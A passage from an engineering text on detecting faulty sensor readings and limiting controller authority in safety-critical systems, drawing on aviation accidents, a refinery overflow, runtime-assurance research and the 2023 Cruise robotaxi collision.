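Software that compared the two altimeters was already on some new aircraft from 2006. It allowed the landing mode only if their readings were within 20 ft of each other. In the Amsterdam accident the readings differed by almost 2,000 ft, but the aircraft was one of about 1,200 older ones that had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use the software. No authority had made the software mandatory, and the Board's tests showed that it did not always prevent the landing mode from engaging wrongly.

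Boeing had reviewed two similar incidents in 2004 and concluded that they were not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to notice and recover. After the crash, it opposed a rule against using the autothrottle when an altimeter fails in flight, arguing that the other altimeter could take over. That argument is reasonable when the system recognises the failure, but in this crash the autothrottle never switched to the working altimeter.

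On the Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, the computers did compare three sensors. They were measuring angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which shows how close an aircraft is to stalling. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigator's report, explains how the flight control computers processed the three values:

- When all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
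- When the first or second value differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This method handled single spikes well, but it could not cope with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second arrived as the stored value expired. When one of the three units supplying the data began to send repeated spikes, the computers acted on the false angle and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

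The faulty unit labelled the spikes as valid. Its self-tests could detect almost every expected fault, but none checked for this type. The unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The ATSB could not establish what triggered this, and it did not have enough evidence to determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

A plain median would have ignored the spikes whatever their timing, because the other two units worked normally. Airbus redesigned the original method even though this was its only known failure of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within certification limits.

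A median would not have helped on XL Airways flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in November 2008 during a test flight before its return to its owner. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, people had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze during the flight.

*Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigator BEA, states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 ft and did not move again. The crew did not know this when they slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection. Australian Aviation's *Pilot error, frozen sensors behind Air NZ A320 crash* reports that the icing kept the protection from triggering, and that the crew were flying at around 3,000 ft, which left little room to recover. All seven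 people on board died.

If two of three angle-of-attack sensors freeze at similar angles, a majority vote rejects the one that still works. Adding more sensors of the same type would not have helped if the same rinse had wetted them all. Airspeed provided another check, because an aircraft that slows down in level flight has to increase its angle of attack to keep the same lift. If the speed falls in level flight and the measured angle stays fixed, the angle reading is suspect, even if several sensors agree on it.

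### Comparing a reading with a physical model

A physical model can make this kind of comparison automatically. The program predicts the reading from other information, such as how long a pump has been running, and subtracts the prediction $\hat{y}$ from the actual reading $y$. Engineers call the difference the residual:

$$r = y - \hat{y}$$

A residual is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and predictions are imperfect. The test therefore compares its square with $S$, the variance that engineers expect when nothing is wrong. It flags the reading when

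$$\frac{r^2}{S} > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the sensor's noise and the prediction error are independent, $S$ is the sum of their variances. Suppose that in the example tank the sensor is typically off by 3 cm and the prediction by 4 cm. Then $S = 9 + 16 = 25$ cm², and a typical residual is 5 cm. A threshold of 9 flags any residual larger than 15 cm.

The prediction also needs regular correction, because small errors in the assumed flows would otherwise add up. Let the program predict the level every minute and then move its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way towards the reading. If a fault makes the reading depart from the true level by a further $d$ each minute, the size of the residual develops as

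$$|r_{k+1}| = (1-K)\,|r_k| + d, \qquad \text{and settles at} \qquad \frac{d}{K}$$

If $K$ is 0.1 and the sensor sticks while the pump is running, $d$ is 5 cm and the residual climbs towards 50 cm. It passes 15 cm in the fourth minute, which leaves about 36 of the tank's 40 minutes to respond.

The same test does not detect slow drift, because each correction moves the estimate toward the false reading. A drift of 1 cm a day is about 0.0007 cm a minute, so the residual settles at 0.007 cm. The test value $r^2/S$ is then about two millionths, against a threshold of 9. After 100 days, the reading and the estimate are both a metre below the true level but still only 0.007 cm apart.

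A smaller $K$ makes the estimate follow the sensor less closely, so drift is easier to detect. But this drift would produce a residual of 15 cm only if $K$ were so small that the prediction ran for about 15 days with little correction. If users draw 4 m of water a day, the model would have to account for 60 m of water in that time to within 15 cm, or 0.25%, which is hard to achieve with ordinary flow meters. A simpler remedy is to measure the level by hand once a month and recalibrate the sensor, which limits the error from this drift to about 30 cm.

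None of these checks gives much assurance against deliberately forged readings.

#### The refinery overflow of 18 January 2009

Figures from the French refinery overflow can be used for a model check. The French Ministry of Ecology records that petrol had been entering the tank at an average of 630 cubic metres an hour since 02:30. At 14:23, when the mechanical high-level alarm sounded, the gauge showed 10.04 m. At 16:45 the reading was steady at 11.135 m.

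In those 2 hours and 22 minutes, about 1,490 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank and the gauge reading rose by 1.095 m. The tank's cross-section was therefore no more than about 1,360 square metres, since raising the level that far in a wider tank would have taken more petrol. With petrol flowing in at 630 cubic metres an hour, the level should have risen by at least 46 cm an hour.

A model that compared only the rise with the inflow would have found nothing wrong for most of the day. The gauge's constant 4 m offset cancels out when the program subtracts one reading from another:

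$$(h_2 - 4) - (h_1 - 4) = h_2 - h_1$$

The residual would have passed 15 cm within 20 minutes of the gauge ceasing to rise, but that was probably too late. Adding the missing 4 m to the final reading gives a level of about 15.1 m, half a metre above the high-level mark. The floating roof had come off its track, and the gauge may have stopped because the roof could rise no further.

Comparing the gauge with the alarm would have worked much sooner. Once the alarm sounded, a program could have predicted a reading of about 14.6 m, the high-level mark. The residual was

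$$r = 10.04 - 14.6 = -4.56\ \text{m}$$

Even if the designer had allowed for a typical error of half a metre, $r^2/S$ would have been about 83. Such a disagreement doesn't normally show which instrument is wrong, but here the known offset explained most of the difference.

The refinery estimated that 10 cubic metres spilled, about one minute of inflow. Stopping the pumps even a few minutes before the tank was full would therefore probably have prevented the spill. Damage and cleaning cost €112,000.

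### The cost of false alarms

Noise occasionally makes a sound reading look wrong. If a program makes $n$ checks a year and each has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, it will produce $np$ false alarms on average. One check a second is about 31.5 million checks a year. Even if only one check in a million goes wrong, that gives

$$31{,}536{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \approx 32\ \text{false alarms a year}$$

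If each false alarm stops a pump at a cost of $500, one sensor's false alarms cost about $16,000 a year. A survey cited by the French Ministry of Ecology found that a typical automated site had more than 2,000 sensors. At the same rate per sensor, such a site would have about 170 false alarms a day.

Real faults may be much rarer. If the sensor fails once in ten years, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine, and staff who assume an alarm is false will nearly always be right. French accident records in ARIA describe a site where newly installed level sensors set off many false alarms during a cold spell. A worker closed the wrong valve and a tank overflowed, but the control room operator could not pick out that tank's alarm among the false ones from neighbouring tanks. By 4 am the retention basin was overflowing too.

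A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. If the residuals follow the usual bell curve, a threshold of 9 gives a false alarm in about one check in 370, and a threshold of about 24 reduces that to one in a million. In the tank, the higher threshold flags residuals above 24.5 cm instead of 15 cm, so the program needs seven minutes instead of four to detect the stuck sensor. That delay matters little in a tank that takes 40 minutes to overflow, but a faster process may not leave enough time for it.

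Another option is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm and the checks are independent, three in a row will do so once in a billion, or about once in 32 years at one check a second. The real improvement is smaller because readings taken a second apart are seldom independent. A wave that disturbs one will usually disturb the next two. A fixed waiting time can also create a gap like the one in the A330's software.

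### Testing with injected faults

In fault injection, engineers replace a sensor's signal with a false one and observe what the system does. They can do this in a simulator, on a test bench or on the real plant with its actuators disconnected. The test measures how long detection takes, which is the first term in the time inequality. It also shows which reading the controller uses afterwards and whether anyone receives a warning.

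| Injected signal | Test on the example tank | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Freeze the reading at 3 m, first with the pump running and then with the pump off and the water still | Quick detection in the first case and no false alarm in the second |
| Drifting | Lower the reading by 1 cm a day, then repeat at faster rates | The slowest drift that the check detects, and the true level by then |
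| Delayed | Pass on readings 20 minutes late, with and without the time of measurement | Whether the controller acts on old readings |
| Conflicting | Make one of three sensors wrong, then give two of them the same wrong value | Which value the controller uses, and whether staff learn of the disagreement |
| Repeated spikes | Vary the time between spikes from a fraction of a second to several minutes | Any spacing that gets past the filter |

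Engineers can run the slow drift in a simulator, which can simulate 100 days in less time. Increasing the drift rate instead would not be an equivalent test, because a faster drift produces a larger residual and is easier to detect.

The last row comes from Qantas 72. Airbus used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, but none of them revealed the weakness. The ATSB found that this work had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. The system would have passed a test with a single spike. If the engineers had thought to test repeated spikes, varying the spacing in steps of a tenth of a second would have included the dangerous interval of 1.2 seconds.

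After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board had all eight certified versions of the autothrottle software tested with negative heights. Some heights were marked as normal and others as "non computed", a label that should keep the system from using the value. The software in the accident aircraft responded as its designers intended. The other manufacturer's software used heights marked "non computed" to enter the landing mode, which the Board considered unsafe. The Board would therefore have learned little about the rest of the fleet by testing only one version.

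An injected signal tests only the parts of the system after the point where engineers inject it. If they type a false level into the controller, they test only the software after that point. If they put a false current on the sensor's cable, they also test the conversion from milliamps to metres. To find a fault like the loose pipes at Taum Sauk, they would have to move the sensor itself or compare its reading with the actual water level.

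## Limiting the controller's power and choosing its fallback

Sensor checks miss some wrong readings, but a designer can reduce the damage by limiting how far the controller may act on any reading. The designer also has to decide what the controller does when a check flags a reading as suspect, because the valve or brake has to be in some position until the doubt is resolved.

### Authority limits

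An authority limit is a fixed bound on how far, how fast or how often a controller may move an actuator. It works even if nobody knows the reading is wrong. In the windup example, a gauge stuck 1 m too low made the controller keep opening the tank's inlet valve from 30%, and the water reached the rim after 36 minutes. Each kind of limit changes that outcome differently.

- **Size.** If the controller may open the valve to 50% at most, the water takes about 52 minutes to reach the rim. The cost is that the tank slowly empties whenever users need more than 50%.
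- **Speed.** If the valve may open by only 0.5% a minute, the water takes 63 minutes. But when demand really does rise by 40% of the valve's range, the valve needs 80 minutes to catch up, and the level drops by about 1.6 m in that time.
- **Repetition.** With the on-off pump, the 30-minute limit on each run stops the water at 4.5 m, but if the program may then start a new run, the tank overflows ten minutes into it. The limit therefore has to cover all pumping until something other than the suspect sensor confirms the level, which means that some legitimate fillings will stop halfway.
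- **Agreement.** The pump may run only while two sensors both show a level below the target. One sensor stuck at a low reading can then no longer flood the tank, but one stuck at a high reading cuts off the supply.

The size and speed limits delay the overflow by 16 and 27 minutes but don't prevent it, so they help only if a person or another device uses the extra time. A limit on single actions is weaker still. If each action can move the actuator by at most $a$, and the controller can act $N$ times before anything stops it, the total movement can reach

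$$N \times a$$

so without a bound on $N$, only the actuator's end stop limits the total.

### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, had limits on the size and speed of each movement but not on the total movement. Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS, according to the US aviation regulator's review (FAA, 2020).

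The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In a few conditions outside normal flight, such as the approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder. MCAS works only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

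MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command, so the longest command takes about nine seconds. In the original design, a false reading could set off this cycle:

1. The sensor gives an angle that is too high. On the Lion Air aircraft, somebody had miscalibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser in the nose-down direction.
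3. A pilot moves it back with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, then releases the switch.
4. The release resets MCAS. The angle still reads too high, so five seconds later MCAS gives another nose-down command.

Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. If MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reverses only 1 degree, the stabiliser ends up 1.5 degrees further nose-down with every cycle, or 6 degrees after four. The FAA found that after several commands the crews could no longer counter the stabiliser using only the elevator, the surface that the control column moves.

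### The redesign and its costs

The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, and its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made Boeing's changes mandatory. The original design had relied on pilots to counter a false activation in time. The FAA now required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

| Change | What the software does | Cost |
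|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | Switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | One bent sensor vane is enough to disable MCAS. Speed Trim, an older function that adjusts the stabiliser as the airspeed changes, goes off too |
| Single activation | Allows one nose-down command, of at most 2.5 degrees, until the angle has fallen well below the threshold again. The trim switch pauses MCAS but no longer resets it | If a real high angle persists after the pilot has trimmed against MCAS, MCAS can add only what remains of that command |
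| Overall limit | Compares the stabiliser with its position at the first activation, and switches MCAS off while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | MCAS and Speed Trim stay off for the rest of the flight, even if every activation was justified |

The 5.5-degree threshold is a compromise. The sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, where the air flows a little differently, so a much smaller threshold would disable MCAS when nothing was wrong. If the readings pass the comparison, the software uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output. Suppose the right sensor reads a steady 4 degrees while the left one swings between 2 and 8. If the previous output was 4, the output stays at 4. The result always lies between the two current readings, so if one sensor is correct, an error in the other that passes the comparison can shift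 the result by at most 5.5 degrees.

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the stabiliser commands from the aircraft's two flight control computers. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the monitor can block those from the faulty computer. This protects against a computer fault but not a bad sensor reading, because the standby computer uses the same sensor data as the active one for this comparison.

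MCAS still runs on a single sensor in one case. If a sensor's electrical circuit fails, the aircraft's air data unit marks that sensor's reading as invalid, and the software uses the other sensor's reading without a comparison. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false activation would still be limited to one command. The second reason is stronger, because such failures are not always independent, as the frozen sensors on the XL Airways A320 showed, and the 2.5-degree limit applies whatever their cause.

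Switching MCAS off so readily makes sense because a flight rarely needs it. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft near the stall with and without MCAS and Speed Trim, and found that its basic stall characteristics met the rules either way. In the comparison $S < pH$ from the discussion of needless stops, the loss from stopping, $S$, is therefore very small, so even a slight chance of a false activation justifies switching MCAS off.

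### Comparing fallbacks

A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when its normal control can no longer be trusted. Five kinds are common, and each is dangerous in some processes.

| Fallback | Where it can work | Where it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | A valve on a steady flow, during a gap of a few seconds in the data | Steering a car through a bend, because the wheels stay turned after the road straightens |
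| Move slowly to a preset value | A furnace burner that can settle at a low flame | Cooling a runaway reaction, which needs full cooling at once |
| Run at reduced speed | A warehouse robot with a dirty camera | An aircraft on approach, because flying slower brings it nearer to a stall |
| Shut down | A pump that fills a storage tank | A ventilator that breathes for a patient |
| Hand over to a person | A ship in open water with an officer on the bridge | A car with less than a second left in which to brake |

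The choice of fallback also depends on what the designer knows about the process. Suppose the level signal in the example tank fails when the water is at 4 m and the valve is 30% open, which lets in as much water as users draw. Holding the valve at 30% is ideal if demand stays the same, but if demand drops to 10%, the water reaches the rim in 50 minutes. Closing the valve rules out an overflow, but at the original demand the tank empties in a little over two hours.

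A preset opening of 20% does not exactly match either level of demand in this example, but the error is small enough that the tank would take 100 minutes to overflow at the lower demand and 400 minutes to run dry at the higher one. If a technician can reach the tank within an hour, the preset value is the only one of these options that is safe at both levels of demand and keeps some water flowing in. If the tank held petrol, a designer would close the valve instead, because an empty petrol tank does less damage than an overflowing one.

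Fallbacks also differ in how much information they need. Holding an output or moving to a preset value requires no sensor reading apart from the actuator's own position. Running at reduced speed gives more time but doesn't correct the error, because the controller is still using the same doubtful readings. For example, a ship steering by a false position can still run aground at half speed. Any fallback that involves a new manoeuvre needs good enough information about the surroundings to carry it out.

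The system must also recognise that something has gone wrong before it can switch to a fallback. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem for self-driving cars. It describes "reactive" methods, which start a fallback after the system has observed or reliably inferred the fault, and "proactive" methods, which prepare for several possibilities while the true one is still unknown. A proactive planner might slow down before a hidden crossing and choose a path from which it can either stop or drive on. According to the review, designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively and use proactive planning mainly for the behaviour of other road users.

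A designer could apply the proactive idea to sensor faults too. If a gauge might be stuck, the controller could fill the tank only as far as would be safe if the gauge were wrong, and wait for a second measurement before adding more. This slows every filling, even when the gauge works, whereas a reactive fallback adds no delay until it starts.

### Runtime assurance and the switching margin

Runtime assurance is an arrangement in which a monitor replaces an unproven controller with a proven one when safety is threatened. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. It has three parts:

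1. A high-performance controller runs the process. It may be too complicated for anyone to prove that it is safe.
2. A simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, stands ready as the fallback.
3. A monitor follows the state of the process and hands control to the simpler controller when the process comes too close to danger.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the process leaves the region from which the fallback can still keep it safe. This region is smaller than the safe region, so if the monitor waits until the process reaches the edge of the safe region, the fallback can no longer recover it. The monitor also has to leave a small margin, because its information is imperfect and switching takes time.

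Suppose an invented underwater robot inspects a harbour wall. Its sonar can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, and it moves towards the wall at 0.02 m/s. From the moment the monitor decides to switch, the fallback controller needs 10 seconds to bring the robot to a standstill. The distance from the wall at which the monitor must switch is at least

$$m = \text{estimation error} + \text{speed} \times \text{delay} = 0.3 + 0.02 \times 10 = 0.5\ \text{m}$$

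In the worst case, the sonar reads 0.5 m when the robot is 0.2 m from the wall, and the robot then travels at most 0.2 m before it stops. The formula slightly overstates this distance because the robot slows down during those 10 seconds.

The margin can make the job impossible. If the robot's camera has to be within 0.4 m of the wall to show cracks, a monitor that switches at 0.5 m will interrupt every inspection. Halving the robot's speed reduces the margin only to 0.4 m, because most of it allows for sonar error. A sonar with an error of 0.1 m would reduce it to 0.3 m at the original speed, so a better sensor can improve performance as well as safety.

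For fast vehicles, braking distance makes up most of the distance at which the monitor must act, so it is better to calculate it separately. The invented car, for example, needed about 43.3 m to stop. If its distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m, the monitor must act at about 43.6 m, and the sensor error is less than 1% of that.

The margin protects only against errors up to the assumed size. If the sonar sticks at 0.8 m, the robot never appears to come near the wall, so the monitor doesn't switch to the fallback controller. Even if it did switch, the fallback would help only if it had another way to locate the wall. A monitor that depends on the same sensor as the main controller must therefore also switch when one of the checks on that sensor fails.

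A monitor also catches only the dangers it was designed to check for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint or cross a restricted area. They ran each method 108 times. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car completed about 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the rest of the mission was still possible raised this to about 73% and reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. The Simplex monitor was not designed to check checkpoints, so the result is only weak evidence against Simplex itself. The faults were in the commands, not the sensors, so the experiment also does not show how well either monitor would work with a false position.

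### Barrier functions and measurement error

Simplex replaces the whole controller at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention, in which a filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter then accepts a command only if

$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa\,h$$

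where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The process may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For the underwater robot, $h$ can simply be the distance $d$ from the wall. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \kappa\,d$$

With $\kappa$ set to 0.1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 cm a second when it is 0.5 m away and at up to 1 cm a second when it is 0.1 m away. The filter reduces faster commands to the limit and does not change slower ones.

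This protects the robot only if $d$ is the true distance. To allow for measurement error, the filter has to apply the condition to every state that is consistent with the reading. If $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error, a command $u$ is acceptable when

$$\min_{|x-\hat{x}|\,\le\,\varepsilon}\left[\dot{h}(x,u) + \kappa\,h(x)\right] \ge 0$$

For the robot, the worst case is that the wall is nearer than the sonar shows by the full error, so the speed limit becomes

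$$v \le \kappa\,(\hat{d} - \varepsilon)$$

At a reading of 0.5 m with an error of up to 0.3 m, the limit drops from 5 to 2 cm a second. At a reading of 0.3 m, the robot has to stop, although it may be as much as 0.6 m from the wall. This wider safety zone slows the work, as the Simplex margin does, and a better sensor shrinks both.

A stuck sensor also defeats the widened filter. If the sonar sticks at 0.5 m when that is the true distance, the filter keeps allowing 2 cm a second, and the robot can hit the wall 25 seconds later. The error starts at zero and passes 0.3 m after 15 seconds. The formula is still sound at that point, but its assumption about $\varepsilon$ is false, and nothing in the calculation reflects this.

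### What a safety gate can guarantee when it cannot see the true state

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine what any monitor can guarantee when it must infer the state from imperfect readings. A "generator" proposes actions, a gate admits or refuses them, and a certified fallback replaces those it refuses. The generator can be any controller, including a learned one that its developers replace every few weeks.

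They begin with a common mistake. Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the generator may try again after a refusal, and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ dangerous proposals gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The generator doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen, because many planners retry as a matter of routine.

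The remedy is for the gate to work out the whole set of permitted actions from its own information, without looking at the proposals. It then has to keep the probability that this set contains any dangerous action below a bound $\bar\alpha_t$ at each step $t$. Wan and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps

$$P(\text{safety violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the safety case for the fallback and the permitted actions is itself wrong. The bound holds for every generator, even one that is trying to cause harm.

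The safety guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The generator must have no way to reach the actuators except through the gate. Engineers must have shown in advance that the permitted actions and the fallback keep the system safe, apart from the residual risk $\eta$. The bound at each step must also hold after any history of readings and actions, which is hard to establish when a trained model estimates the sensor error. The risks also add up over time. A gate that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so keeping the total below 1% a day requires a risk of about one in nine million at each step.

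Their second result sets a limit for every possible gate. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the readings from the two states differ only slightly. Let $\delta$ measure the difference on a scale from 0, for readings with identical probabilities, to 1, for readings that never overlap. The gate should admit the action with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ in the safe state and at most $\bar\alpha$ in the dangerous one. Because the gate sees only the readings, its probability of admitting the action can differ between the two states by no more than $\delta$. It follows that

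$$\bar\alpha \ge 1 - \beta - \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

In the example tank, the level may really be 3 m, or the sensor may be stuck at 3 m while the water is at the rim. If the record of past readings is the same in both cases, $\delta$ is zero. If the gate must wrongly allow pumping into the full tank no more than 1% of the time, it can then allow pumping into the low tank no more than 1% of the time, so it is useless for controlling the level. Better software cannot remove this limit, so the designer has to add information that separates the two cases, such as a float switch near the rim, which increases $\delta$.

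As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, it was already known that a controller cannot respond differently to situations it cannot tell apart. Their contribution is to quantify the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Engineers still have to find $\delta$ for a real sensor, including its rare faults, which is probably harder than applying the formula.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started a fallback manoeuvre and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs this timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, with times relative to the taxi's impact.

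| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph in the next lane, in view of the taxi's cameras. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane about 21.5 ft ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly. |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detection system registers a side impact. |
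| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement. |
| 5.8 s | The software detects the wheel slip and starts to slow the taxi. |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 ft at up to 7.7 mph. |

Self-driving car engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The taxi had already stopped at 1.78 seconds and began moving again a twentieth of a second later.

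Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the taxi either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on where the impact had occurred, how severe it seemed and which other road users were involved. The choice of fallback therefore relied on the software's perception of the crash, and when the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, it chose to pull over.

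According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The manoeuvre was therefore pointless as well as harmful. The investigators found no hardware or software breakdown. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

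The manoeuvre's authority limit was far too generous, allowing the taxi to travel up to 100 ft. The taxi stopped after 20 ft because of another wrong conclusion. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was A Big Enough Deal To Fix The Cars* quotes the investigation as saying that a diagnostic had indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. The wheel was actually spinning because a person was trapped under the taxi, but stopping was still the right response. A stop is therefore useful when the cause of a disturbance is unclear, provided that standing still is safe.

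Staying stopped in traffic has drawbacks. Cruise taxis had already drawn public criticism for blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the decision to move after a collision. He argues that a short wait for remote staff would still have been justified. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting even half a minute would have blocked one lane for that long, which is a minor disruption after a collision with a person.

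Koopman warns that the two reports probably present the events in the light most favourable to Cruise, and that parts of one are blacked out. In its recall notice, Cruise says that the Nissan threw the pedestrian onto the ground, and it links the defect to people lying low in the taxi's path. Koopman concludes from the reports that she was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before it ran over her. If he is right, the notice describes the dangerous situation too narrowly, which matters for the repair.

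Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the update. From driving records and simulations, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over five million miles before the accident, according to the investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At the estimated rates, we would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average over that distance. One accident is compatible with the upper end of Cruise's range and would be unlikely at the lower end, but a single accident is too little data to establish the true rate.

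The update corrects the response to this kind of crash, but a taxi that chooses between fallbacks still has to classify each collision correctly. Koopman proposes a stricter condition, that after any collision the vehicle must not move again until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. The taxi's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area close to and under the vehicle, so after an impact like this one it could not have met that condition and would have had to wait for a person to check.

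## Independent shutdown systems and physical barriers

Authority limits and fallbacks are part of the control system, so a fault in that system can disable them too. An independent shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is used only to bring the process to a safe state. Physical barriers, such as overflow pipes and relief valves, need no program. Either can stop an accident that the controller is causing.

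### A separate shutdown system

The float switch at 4.6 m in the example tank is a very small shutdown system. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* (2024) describes the parts of a larger one, which has sensors, a "logic solver" that compares their measurements with a preset value, and a "final element", such as a shutdown valve. In the tank, the float is the sensor, its electrical contact is the logic solver, and a second power switch on the pump is the final element.

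A shutdown system has a simpler task than a controller because it monitors only one threshold and has no target to hold. Brazendale (1995) recalls that engineers in the process industries had used vents, relief valves and electrical relays for protection because they doubted that computers were reliable, and that this was changing by the mid-1990s. Programmable systems can test themselves, which a relay cannot, but they can also contain programming errors. Where one threshold is enough, a relay or a float switch is still a reasonable choice.

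Designers usually arrange a shutdown so that losing power triggers it. In the tank, a current through the float's contact holds the pump's second switch closed, so a cut wire stops the pump. Similarly, in many shutdown valves, air pressure holds the valve open and a spring closes it if the pressure is lost. The drawback is that a broken wire causes a shutdown even when nothing else is wrong.

### What independence requires

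After Buncefield, the official investigation recommended automatic overfill protection for similar depots. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, quotes the requirement that this protection be "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system". A separate box with its own cable may still not be independent. To check, a reviewer can assume that each part of the normal control loop in turn has failed in the worst possible way, and work out whether the shutdown would still happen.

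| What should be separate | How a reviewer can check it | Example of a hidden link |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Disconnect the control sensor during a test and see whether the shutdown still responds | Several alarms that all use one tank gauge |
| Sensing point | Find the spot on the real pipe or vessel, and list the valves and planned work that could cut it off | Two gas regulators sensing the same abandoned main |
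| Measuring principle | List the changes in the liquid or the weather that would mislead both sensors | Two pressure sensors in a tank that now holds a lighter fuel |
| Logic | Halt the controller's program and trigger the shutdown | One computer that runs both functions |
| Actuator | Assume that the control valve or pump relay has jammed | A shutdown that can only send "stop" to the relay that has stuck |
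| Power and other supplies | Turn off each supply in turn, including compressed air and hydraulic fluid | Several shutdown valves fed by one hydraulic unit |
| Maintenance | Compare the names, dates and procedures in the calibration records | One technician who sets every sensor on a vessel the same wrong way |

The French Ministry of Ecology records an ammonia leak in August 1997 that began when an electrical fault produced a false signal that a compressor had shut off. The signal closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from a vessel, the vessel filled up, and a local device meant to release only gas let the liquid escape. The local control system gave no alarm, and the safety system depended on the process control system. Workers suffered ammonia poisoning. Afterwards the site installed a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

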